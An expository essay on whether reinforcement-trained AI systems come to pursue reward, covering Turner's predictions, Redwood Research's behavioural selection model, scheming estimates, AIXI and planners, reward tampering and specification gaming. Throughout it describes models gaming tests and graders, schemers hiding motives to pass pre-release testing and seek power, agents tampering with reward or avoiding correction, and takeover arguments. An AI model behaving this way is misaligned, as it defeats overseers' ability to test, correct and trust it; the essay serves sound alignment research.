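By 2025 reward hacking was common in language models, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his view. In a follow-up essay that December, he answered that it did not. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests. A reward optimiser would try to increase the reward number itself, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner admitted that he had drafted a concession before he remembered this distinction.

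The distinction is sound, but intermediate cases are possible. A model might acquire the goal of having its tasks count as solved, and use tricks that no earlier reward had strengthened, without having any goal about the number stored in the computer. Such a model would be consistent with Turner's prediction. But reading the grader would be more useful for predicting the model's behavior than his account suggests, because the model would be aiming at something close to what the grader checks.

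Turner did withdraw one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began pursuing it early in reinforcement learning. At that stage the system would know nothing about reward, so training would have no such pursuit to strengthen. People seemed to fit this pattern, since they love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning starts. In the worked example, the feature for thoughts about reward already exists and may be active during the first update.

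He explained that in 2022 he had been picturing a robot and did not yet understand language models well. A single sentence in the original essay did mention that pretraining would change the starting computations in ways he had not analysed.

The follow-up gives two more reasons why Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and a model that takes itself to be a clever AI system may act accordingly. It also now seems easy to make a reward optimiser on purpose, by instructing or training a model to put reward first. Turner kept his claims about definitions and the meaning of reward functions, and he still expects that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously.

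This prediction has less support than it did. The argument about the button assumed that an agent would develop values before it learned about reward, and that by then its values would be strong enough to resist. A language model already has both values and knowledge of reward when reinforcement learning starts, and experiments are needed to find out which of them training strengthens more.

### Two predictions

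Turner stated his expectation as two predictions that evidence could refute. The first is that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
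- The behaviour emerged from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or fine-tuning on examples of maximising it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task does not count.

A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would be enough.

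His second prediction is that, even if such a system appears, its behaviour will depend on what its training text said about AI. To refute this, researchers would first have to refute the first prediction. They would then have to reproduce the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, show that it persists after they reliably remove the model's stereotypes about misbehaving AI, or show by credible analysis that reinforcement learning alone produced it.

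Turner supports the first prediction with an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely altered its own reward code. Three months after he made the predictions, *Physics of RL* reported that explicit reasoning about reward had already emerged in real training without anyone intending it. This does not refute him, because a model can reason about reward without preferring it to the task or interfering with the reward signal. So the first prediction had not failed as of March 2026, and the second cannot fail unless the first does.

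The criteria are stricter than the claim they are meant to test, because a model could choose every action in expectation of a high score and never tamper with anything. Turner counts this as reward optimisation too, but says that nobody knows how to test for it reliably, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model's written reasoning does not establish its motive either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using shorthand for doing well, repeating a phrase from its pretraining, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

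## The view that reward selects among many possible motives

Different motives can earn the same reward, so Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treat training as selecting among them. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, they describe an agent as a collection of computations that each influence its decisions. A computation's influence is the difference it makes to what the agent does. Training increases that influence to the extent that the computation causes behaviour that earns reward. Turner's rubbish-grabbing computation gains influence this way, and so would a desire for reward, if the robot had one and it led to the same grabs.

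The outcome also depends on what the agent was inclined to do before training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on how plausible each hypothesis was initially and on the evidence. If one motive starts out a thousand times less likely than another and training favours it a hundredfold, it is still ten times less likely at the end. They therefore do not simply predict that the agent will end up with the motive that earns the most reward.

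### A causal graph for a coding agent

Their main example is an agent that writes programs. Its reward in each training episode is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. A simplified version of their causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, looks like this:

program and reply → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

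A computation has "influence in deployment" if it still affects the model's behaviour once the company deploys the model. In this simple version, reward is the only cause of that influence. To predict whether training will favour a motive, we work out what an agent with that motive would do, then follow the arrows to see whether those actions lead to influence in deployment.

Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the distant future. It needs long-term power for that. To get it, the agent must be deployed with its aim intact, and for that it needs reward now. If it is competent and understands its situation, it will try to pass the tests and score well with the reward model. We can predict this without knowing how it will write any particular program.

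Whether training favours a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do, even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose the training system copies each reward into a log file, and an agent wants the number in that file to be high. If its best way to do this is to pass more tests, it raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so the motive gains influence. If it can edit the file, it may raise only the logged number, and then the motive does not gain influence.

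### Three kinds of motive that earn high reward

Mallen and Shlegeris call a motive "fit" if it leads to behaviour that gives the motive influence. They identify three kinds that could be about as fit as possible in this graph: fitness-seeking, scheming and a patchwork of narrower drives.

A fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment for its own sake, or wants something that closely causes that influence, such as reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes reward-seekers, which want a high reward for the current episode, from influence-seekers, which want to keep affecting what the model does, even if that means less reward now. Developers could in theory tell them apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the behaviour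 away, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to avoid being caught.

A third possibility is an agent that chooses each action only for the return that follows it. When a language model receives a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, each action's return equals the reward for the whole episode. Training therefore does not favour an agent that cares about the episode over one that cares about each action separately. Redwood Research thinks the difference could matter for safety, because seizing power in one action would be nearly impossible and the agent might not coordinate its separate actions.

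Schemers, such as the paperclip agent, want something they can get only by being deployed, usually because it requires long-term power. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines scheming as trying to score well in training in order to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and is trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. His main reason for concern, which Cotra also gave, is that many different long-term aims would give a model a reason to score well.

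Schemers may still earn less reward than reward-seekers. A schemer might give up reward to copy itself out of the company's computers, or reveal itself by mistaking a trap for a real opportunity. It also has to understand its situation well enough to connect its present task with a long-term goal, while a model with a simple drive to pass tests doesn't need to.

A patchwork, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge", is a set of narrower motives that together earn high reward. One motive might be to pass tests, including faulty ones, and another to make replies sound confident to the reward model. Some of these motives may be fixed rules rather than aims. If a company uses only a few kinds of reward function, one motive for each could be enough.

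A patchwork of drives does worse when training keeps presenting situations that none of the drives covers. If the model can still work out what would earn reward, success strengthens the broader motive that led it to work this out. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorising their training text. A reader pointed out that larger language models also memorise a growing proportion of that text word for word, so broad and narrow solutions can develop together.

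After deployment, a reward-seeker might go on acting as if it were in training, while a schemer would look for ways to gain power. A patchwork's behavior would depend on its particular drives, and it might carry on as before. Another reader objected that any of the three could turn out well or badly, since a model might play along in training to protect good values. Mallen replied that schemers are still far more dangerous than fitness-seekers, and that even a well-meaning schemer would worry him because it would resist correction.

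### Why the intended motive can earn less

A programming job might be scored by ten tests, worth one point each, and a reward model that rates the reply out of 5. One of the tests is faulty. A model motivated to do what the customer asked writes a correct program, passes nine tests and reports the faulty one. If the reward model gives this slightly discouraging reply a 3, the total is 12. A model motivated by reward passes all ten tests and writes a cheerful reply that scores 4, for a total of 14. Wherever such flaws occur, training favours the second model's motive over the one the developers intended.

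The difference disappears if the tests are sound and the reward model scores replies as the developers would. Developers can also bring the two motives closer through inoculation prompting, which means asking in the training instructions for the behaviour the flawed reward encourages. If the customer has asked for a program that passes all the tests no matter what, then passing the faulty test is part of what the customer asked for.

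The intended motive may survive training on a flawed reward. Training usually stops well short of the highest possible reward, and a small unintended drive could earn most of the reward that the intended motive misses. For example, a model might be helpful in general but have a habit of satisfying faulty tests.

Training might also change what the model believes instead of what it wants. If a well-intentioned model loses reward for refusing to write the expected answers into its program, it might conclude that its developers want the answers written in. It would then behave in training just like a model that wanted reward. But if the developers convinced it that they disliked the practice, it would have a reason to stop, whereas a reward-seeker would stop only if it expected to lose reward.

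### How the starting model can decide between equal motives

If two motives earn the same reward, we might expect training to leave their balance unchanged. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, shows that it need not. The model has a number η for each motive, and a higher number makes the motive more likely to guide an attempt. The average policy gradient update is

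Δηᵢ = α × wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Here wᵢ is the current probability of motive i, rᵢ is its average reward, r̄ is the average reward across all motives, and α is the learning rate. Two motives with the same reward have the same value in the brackets, but the more probable one gets a larger update because its wᵢ is larger.

Suppose that a model acts on a wish to help in 20% of attempts and on a wish for reward in 10%. Both lead to success, which earns a reward of 1. In the other 70%, it does something ineffective and receives 0. Training in small steps raises the success rate, and by the time it reaches 99%, the model acts on the wish to help in about 92% of attempts and on the wish for reward in about 7%. Swapping the two starting percentages swaps the final ones but leaves the path of the success rate unchanged. An observer who knew the reward function and saw every training score could not tell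 the two runs apart.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove more generally that in any mixture of fixed policies trained this way, those with less than the highest reward eventually disappear, and among those tied for the highest, whichever starts out more likely keeps extending its lead. The paper describes its mechanism as a special case of the behavioural selection model.

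They also tested it on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained the model to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Alice answered correctly when the question was labelled "A" and refused when it was labelled "B", and Bob did the opposite. The model learned to play each about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on the same questions labelled "B" fell from 40% to zero.

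The model could still answer the questions, since only the label differed. The reward function gave correct answers full marks and contained no hint that the model should refuse anything. An observer would have had to know about Alice and Bob to predict the refusals. But the researchers deliberately included both characters, so the experiment shows that this kind of selection can happen in a language model but gives little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

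Chance also matters, because real training uses a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started evenly balanced between two equally good options often ended up favouring one, depending on which the model happened to sample early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* therefore distinguishes between exploring actions and exploring motives. A model tries out different reasons for acting as well as different actions, and the reward constrains the reasons much less than the actions.

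If the motives do not earn equal reward, a favourable start may only delay a bad result, so the length of training can matter as much as where the model starts. Geodesic also simulated a model that could attempt tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. When cheating was rare enough at first, the model learned to be honest, then switched to cheating after much longer training.

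### Simplicity, counting and speed

Researchers have also tried to work out from general principles which motives a network is likely to develop. Their arguments point in different directions.

A single aim that applies everywhere might take fewer of the network's parameters to store than a long list of drives. If training favours simple solutions, this supports fitness-seeking and scheming over patchworks of drives. Schemers may have a further advantage, because with so many possible long-term goals, some are likely to be very simple. But Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal saves many parameters. Any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a simpler goal reduces only the parameters needed to guide the model's choices using those concepts.

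The counting argument for scheming is that many more goals lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of becoming a reward-seeker, and there are 1,000 long-term goals, each with a 0.01% chance. The total chance of a schemer is 10%, ten times the chance of a reward-seeker. If each long-term goal had only a 0.0001% chance, the total would be 0.1%, a tenth of the chance of a reward-seeker. So the number of goals doesn't show which outcome is more likely unless we also know roughly how likely the network is to learn each goal. A reader of the essay by Mallen and Shlegeris made this objection, and it seems right.

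Schemers are slower because they have to do extra reasoning. Before each task, a schemer has to work out why scoring well serves its distant goal and check whether this is its chance to escape. A reward-seeker can skip that reasoning, and a patchwork can also skip reasoning about reward. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage schemers have in simplicity. He also suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage, for instance by putting models under more time pressure.

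One reader doubted that speed belongs among the model's prior inclinations, since slow reasoning should matter only if it lowers reward. Mallen agreed for cases where developers penalise long answers. But a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence before producing each token, regardless of the reward.

A model might also lose reasoning that it doesn't use during training. A schemer may never meet a training situation where its long-term goal requires anything except earning reward. The part of the network that would make it stop seeking reward then does nothing, and Redwood Research suggests that this part might degrade until only a fitness-seeker is left. None of these arguments includes a measurement of the effect's strength, so they are more useful for designing experiments than for predicting what motives a particular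 model will learn.

### What repeated testing selects

Reward is only one of the things that determine which computations have influence in deployment. Companies test a model before they release it, and if they dislike the results they can retrain it or withhold it. Cheating may therefore raise a model's reward in training but lower its chance of release. Once we add this to the causal graph, a pure reward-seeker is no longer as fit as possible, because it would fail an accurate test.

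Ideally, testing would leave only models with the intended motives, but influence-seekers and schemers have a reason to pass the tests because they want to be deployed. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep finding misbehaviour and training against it will end up with a model that hides its motives better. A reward-seeker might learn to distrust honest tests. Developers could avoid this by never training against their tests, but if every new model then failed, they would have to choose between releasing a visibly flawed model, training against the tests after all, and falling behind their competitors.

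Updating a model on recent work does not necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues built a model out of three characters, with cutoff years of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each character answered questions labelled with years up to its cutoff and refused any with a later label. At first the model mostly played the 2024 character. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and a further round on 2026 did the same for the 2026 character. After each round the model still refused every question labelled 2027. None of the three characters answered those questions, so selecting among them could not have produced a model that did. A richer mixture of characters might have given a better result.

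### What the behavioural selection model leaves out

In the original essay, Mallen and Shlegeris admit that some training may depend too much on the order of events for their causal graph to be much use. For example, developers might catch a model cheating early on and penalise it a few times. The model might then never try a subtler way of cheating that would have earned more reward. To predict this, an observer would have to follow the training step by step, which is closer to Turner's account of how reward shapes an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris also think advanced AI systems might one day design their successors in fine detail, in which case simple selection by reward would explain much less.

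In May 2026 Mallen added a correction that he considered more important. The model leaves out what happens when an AI thinks about its own aims. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had pointed out this omission in a comment. Mallen wrote that reflection might even be the main cause of an AI's motives. Reflection could be especially likely to displace a desire for reward. Redwood Research notes that "reward" is hard to apply to some situations a powerful AI might face, such as having complete control of the system that assigns its reward. An AI that thought about such cases might settle on some other goal. An AI also has little reason to preserve aims that concern only the present task, so even a weak long-term goal might eventually replace them.

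Mallen also wished he had put more emphasis on culture. The essay's appendix had discussed it, using the example of a memory store that lets ideas spread because every copy of a model can read and write to it. In 2026 he argued that cultural evolution explains much of human motivation that selection among our ancestors does not. He expects the same of AI systems once they can work coherently for long enough, though he thought current ones still accumulated too many errors. In a later post, Mallen warned that an AI with largely benign motives at release could develop dangerous ones during deployment. If so, even someone with perfect knowledge of the reward function and the starting model could predict an agent's motives only for a while.

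### When reasoning about reward takes over

The equations in *Physics of RL* show how much the course of training depends on where the agent starts. As before, p is the probability that the agent reasons about reward, and S and L are its average rewards when it does and doesn't. Training raises the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), at a rate of p(1 − p)(S − L).

Suppose S is 0.7 and L is 0.3, a gap of 0.4. If the agent reasons about reward in half of its attempts, the rate is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If it does so in one attempt in a hundred, the rate is 0.0099 × 0.4, or about 0.004. Reasoning about reward has the same advantage in both cases, but training increases its frequency about 25 times more slowly in the second because the agent so rarely tries it.

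Meanwhile, the habits improve with practice. When p starts at 1%, nearly every attempt trains the habits. If both kinds of skill improve at the same basic rate, L reaches 0.7 by the time p has risen to about 1.01%. After that, the habits earn more reward than reasoning about reward does, so training lowers p. When p starts at 50%, reasoning about reward gets as much practice as the habits at first, and then more, so p passes 85% and keeps rising.

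Training can also select for reasoning about reward that has no advantage at the start, if the agent gets better at it quickly enough. *Physics of RL* calls this speed of improvement "learnability". For example, an agent that thinks about the grader might try more promising strategies and learn faster than one that relies on habit. But a specialised drive might suggest better strategies than a general interest in the grader.

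Varied training can still lead to reward-seeking, and the essay calls the smallest number of environments that does so the critical diversity. For the agent that starts at 1%, we can estimate this number at about 70 if reasoning about reward carries over perfectly between environments, habits do not carry over at all, and S stays at 0.7. The change is abrupt, since p reaches only about 13% before the habits catch up with 66 environments, but about 99% with 75. For an agent that starts at 0.1%, the critical number is about 700.

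*Physics of RL* finds much the same pattern in less uniform simulations, where the agent learns some environments faster than others and learning carries over mainly between similar ones. The rarer reasoning about reward was at the start, the higher the critical diversity, and the rate of increase was similar across the three arrangements of environments tested.

These results rest on several untested simplifications. The essay treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, although thinking about what a grader wants and planning to alter the grader may develop separately. It also assumes that the effects of learning in different environments add up. If skill at ordinary work also helps an agent that is reasoning about reward, as seems likely for a programmer trying to satisfy a grader, training would select reward-seeking more easily than the equations predict. On the other hand, the equations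 leave out any disadvantage from the extra reasoning. A reader argued that if a reward-seeker depends on the same skills as agents with other motives, training may gain more from improving those skills directly.

The effect of variety depends most on the assumption about how well habits carry over. If they carried over as well as reasoning about reward does, adding environments would speed up both equally. The agent that started at 1% would reach only about 1.01% before its habits caught up, however many environments its developers used.

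## Whether it matters that the agent plans with the reward

The policies discussed so far mostly act without using any reward. Other systems estimate how much reward each available action would bring, then choose the action with the highest estimate. Turner accepted that his argument does not cover one such system, AIXI. Because these systems use reward estimates in every decision, the reward function should be a better guide to their behaviour, though how much better depends on what they compute when they choose.

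### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises reward in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Its inventor, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment, and the last sum covers every program that fits what AIXI has seen so far and the future it is considering. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. The alternating max and Σ mean that AIXI plans the best action at every future step and averages over what it might observe in between.

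Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its history. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 13-bit program, with an eighth of the weight, predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is about 0.89 for left and 1.11 for right. So AIXI goes right, even if it has never gone right before and assigns an 89% probability to getting no reward. Turner's objection about untried actions doesn't apply here.

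No computer can run AIXI exactly, although Hutter describes an approximation that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker from scratch. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

AIXI is the clearest case of an agent that pursues reward, but it never sees the reward function. It receives only numbers and has to infer what produces them. An observer can therefore predict its behaviour from the function only if AIXI has no other way to raise the numbers. Hutter thought it would probably not hack its own reward system, since it would lose later reward by dying early, but he listed the possibility that it would threaten its teacher as something to investigate. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software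 demonstration, includes a tile that lets the agent replace all its later rewards with a number around 10¹⁶.

### Planners and tree search

A planner that has the reward function's code can apply it directly to each future it predicts, as value iteration did in the corridor. To predict what the planner will do, an observer then needs to know the function, the planner's model of the environment and how far ahead the planner looks. In the corridor, a planner that starts in the first cell and looks only five steps ahead takes the reward of 10, because the reward of 100 is ten steps away.

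AlphaZero comes close to this in chess and Go. It knows the rules, and it simulates many continuations before each move. Within a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program uses the network's estimate of the final result, or the actual result if the game is over. It includes this value in the averages for the moves that led there. In a match, the program plays the move that it simulated most often.

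MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), runs a similar search without knowing the rules. It converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, then predicts how a move would change that list and what reward would follow. Training adjusts these predictions to match the rewards MuZero observed and the better estimates its search produced. The search does not use the real reward function, so MuZero chooses moves based on its predictions.

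Dreamer, a family of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also learns to predict rewards, but it uses those predictions during training to improve a policy on simulated sequences of events. When it acts, it runs that policy without simulating what might follow. PlaNet, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, compared simulated action sequences before each move. So an agent with a learned model of the world does not necessarily use it to predict reward when choosing an action.

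### Choosing the best of several samples

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n replies, a grader scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The model does no planning. An observer can predict the returned reply from the grader only if they also know which replies the model tends to write.

Suppose one reply in a thousand exploits a flaw in the grader and outscores every honest reply. If users see only the highest-scoring of n sampled replies, the chance that they see an exploit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 0.1% for a single reply, about 1.6% for 16 and about 63% for 1,000. Selection makes the exploit far more common in what users see without changing the model's weights or making the model aim for a high score.

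An ordinary policy network is at the far end of the range. It doesn't calculate reward when it chooses an action unless it learned to do so during training.

These systems respond differently if the designer rewrites the reward function after training and leaves the networks unchanged:

| System | Effect of the new reward function |
|---|---|
| AIXI | None until the new rewards arrive, after which it revises its predictions |
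| Planner with the function's code | Its next choice follows the new function |
| AlphaZero | Search uses the new rewards where it reaches the end of a game, but the network's estimates still reflect the old ones |
| MuZero and Dreamer | None until someone retrains them |
| Best-of-n | The next reply is the sample that the new function scores highest |
| Policy network | Usually none |

### When the estimate is wrong

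A planner that uses a learned estimate of reward chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which tends to be a plan whose reward is overestimated. For example, a planner might compare 100 plans whose true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using estimates with independent errors that follow the same distribution. On average, the plan it chooses has an estimated reward of about 3.5 and a true reward of about 1.8, while the best available plan has a true reward of about 2.5.

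With 10,000 plans, the chosen plan looks worth about 5.4 but is really worth about 2.7. Searching harder still helps in this example, but it also increases the overestimate. If a few plans have much larger errors than the rest, a harder search can produce a worse result because it is more likely to find those plans.

More search can correct AlphaZero's estimates, because some simulations reach finished games and use their actual results. MuZero's search compares predictions only with other predictions, so it lacks this check. Further training can correct a move that MuZero overvalues, because it tends to play the move, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. But it may never play a move it undervalues, in which case the error may persist. Anyone predicting a planner's choices should therefore examine its learned estimates, especially in situations where it has little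 experience.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Even a planner with perfect predictions can depart from what its designer wrote if it is able to change the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case by distinguishing two things a planner might maximise. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under version Θ of the function, and let k be the present moment. A planner that predicts its future reward signal maximises

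R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

A planner that judges the future by its present reward function maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. There are two diamonds and five rocks, and the agent can rewrite the function to give 1 for rocks too. Bringing only the diamonds scores 2, whether the agent plans by predicting its future reward signal or by applying the present function to predicted outcomes. Rewriting the function and bringing everything would produce a signal of 7, but the present function gives that outcome 2 − 5 = −3. So only an agent that plans by predicting the signal has a reason to rewrite the function.

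A planner that uses its current reward function may still have a reason to protect that function from correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. In one of their examples, the function rewards rocks by mistake and is corrected if the agent walks past the user. A planner that foresees that the correction would change its later choices avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The researchers' solution is a planner that chooses each action as if its current function would govern all its later choices. This planner has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and ends up collecting diamonds.

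These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, an agent might change its function to convince them that it will cooperate. The agent might also falsify the function's input, for instance by sticking pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. One proposed remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are instead of to the camera image. This works only if the function interprets those beliefs correctly.

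In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter say that developers could convert most planning algorithms to use the present reward function fairly easily, but that algorithms without a model of the environment may be harder to convert. MuZero is hard to place in either category because it scores imagined futures with its present reward predictor, but training fits that predictor to the reward signal. If tampering raised the signal during training, the predictor would learn to rate tampering highly. If tampering never happened during training, nobody could work out from the reward function how the predictor would rate it.

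An agent can tamper with its reward without planning. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO learned to fill the reward signal themselves and left their tasks unsolved.

### Whether a planner would test its reward channel

Cohen and colleagues' magic box raises a further difficulty, because their agent has to work out what its reward measures. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen sets out five assumptions that together lead an advanced agent to take control of its reward:

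- It forms hypotheses about where reward comes from at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
- It does not start out treating "reward is what the camera sees" as far less plausible than "reward is what the box displays".
- It can test the difference cheaply.
- Some sequence of actions available to it would give it lasting control.

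A test is worth more the longer the agent expects to go on acting. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 a day, controlling the camera would earn 1 a day if the camera hypothesis is true, and the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 5%. Testing it means giving up one day's ordinary reward. With 1,000 days left, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.4 × 999, or about 20, far more than the 0.6 given up. With five days left, the expected gain is only 0.08, so the test is not worthwhile. This is one reason Cohen thinks agents that care only about the near future would be safer.

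*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that judges each action by the worst prediction among its reasonably plausible models. If camera control is worth 0.1 a day under the box hypothesis, the agent also values it at 0.1, so it prefers ordinary work and never runs the test. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) suggests a different design, in which the agent treats reward as evidence about what people value and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to take over the signal. Predicting either agent's behaviour requires knowing both the reward function and how the agent interprets reward.

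In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter drew the much broader conclusion that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on all five assumptions. The third assumption fails for chess programs, which Cohen treats as an exception, and he has designed agents that violate the second.

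### Turner and Gwern on search

Turner does not think adding tree search to a network makes reward the target of the whole system. In an exchange with Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, he argued that AlphaZero's network learns from past rewards how to evaluate positions, and that search then amplifies whatever the network learned. The system might be aiming at something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would concede that reward is the target of a system that got most of its power from searching directly over reward.

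Gwern replied that search removes such errors. If the tree grows large enough, every line ends in a finished game with its true reward, and the network just saves time. He gave the example of Go programs that use search, which give up territory when ahead to make victory safer and take big risks when behind, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

The Go example is good evidence that search can override a preference for territory, but not that the program pursues a reward signal beyond winning, because its model contains only legal moves and their results. In Turner's sense, a reward optimiser would choose getting the reward without winning over winning without the reward, and AlphaZero never faces that choice. Gwern's argument also relies on a complete search tree, which no program can search in chess. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking six moves ahead, counting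 both players' moves, gives 729 million sequences. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, so the network largely determined which positions the search examined.

Gwern's argument about policies that have no built-in search is harder for Turner to answer. Gwern's example, credited to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the better lever and keeps pulling it after the other lever becomes better. If a network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, the same policy gradient can train it to notice the change and switch levers without further weight updates.

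In a version where the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure on the left lever divides by four the odds that it is the better one. An ideal learner that began 99% sure of the left lever would switch after four failures in a row. A network that learned to do this would be using its rewards to decide what to do, even though the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

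This shows that Turner cannot infer that a policy will not optimise reward just because a model-free algorithm trained it. But the network might use reward only as evidence about which lever is better, as a person uses a test result, without having the goal of controlling the signal. Gwern also notes that planning takes a lot of computation, so a system that plans successfully may later replace the planning with habits that take less.

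Others expect capable agents to plan because people want AI systems that can carry out long projects. That is a good reason to expect planning, but a project's goal need not be reward. To support his view, Turner would have to show that agents with accurate models of their own training still prefer the task when they foresee more reward without it, and that more search does not reverse this preference. Gwern would have to show that search at a realistic scale corrects what the network learned, and that agents that plan outside closed games follow the reward when it conflicts with the task.

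## Whether a flaw in the reward predicts a flaw in the agent

Few reward functions score exactly what their designers want. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification, and they call it reward hacking when an agent exploits it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one but rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down. In another, a boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it kept circling through the same targets instead of finishing the race.

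In hindsight, it is easy to see how both reward functions led to these results. But the collection includes only flaws that agents exploited, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent trained on a flawed reward still behaves well.

### Why nearly every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward function that trains the agent, which they call the proxy, with the true reward, which scores what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

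J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the expected return, so a change from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and cares about all three equally. If the reward covers only the attic, the reward and the owner's goal form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always or never cleans a given room, the pair is not hackable, because a higher score never comes with fewer clean rooms.

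This guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1. On average, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 but cleans 1.9 rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every finite environment. When policies may choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions can avoid being hackable across all policies only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so for any other pair, some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because such changes are possible there too.

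Nearly every imperfect reward function is hackable, so a designer learns very little from finding out that a particular one is. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability does not account for how bad the worse policy is or how likely training is to reach it. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite other researchers' experiments, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings with deliberately flawed rewards. They advise checking a trained policy before deploying it, however good the reward function looks.

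### Why performance can rise before it falls

Flawed rewards often work well at first. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically how this happens during training.

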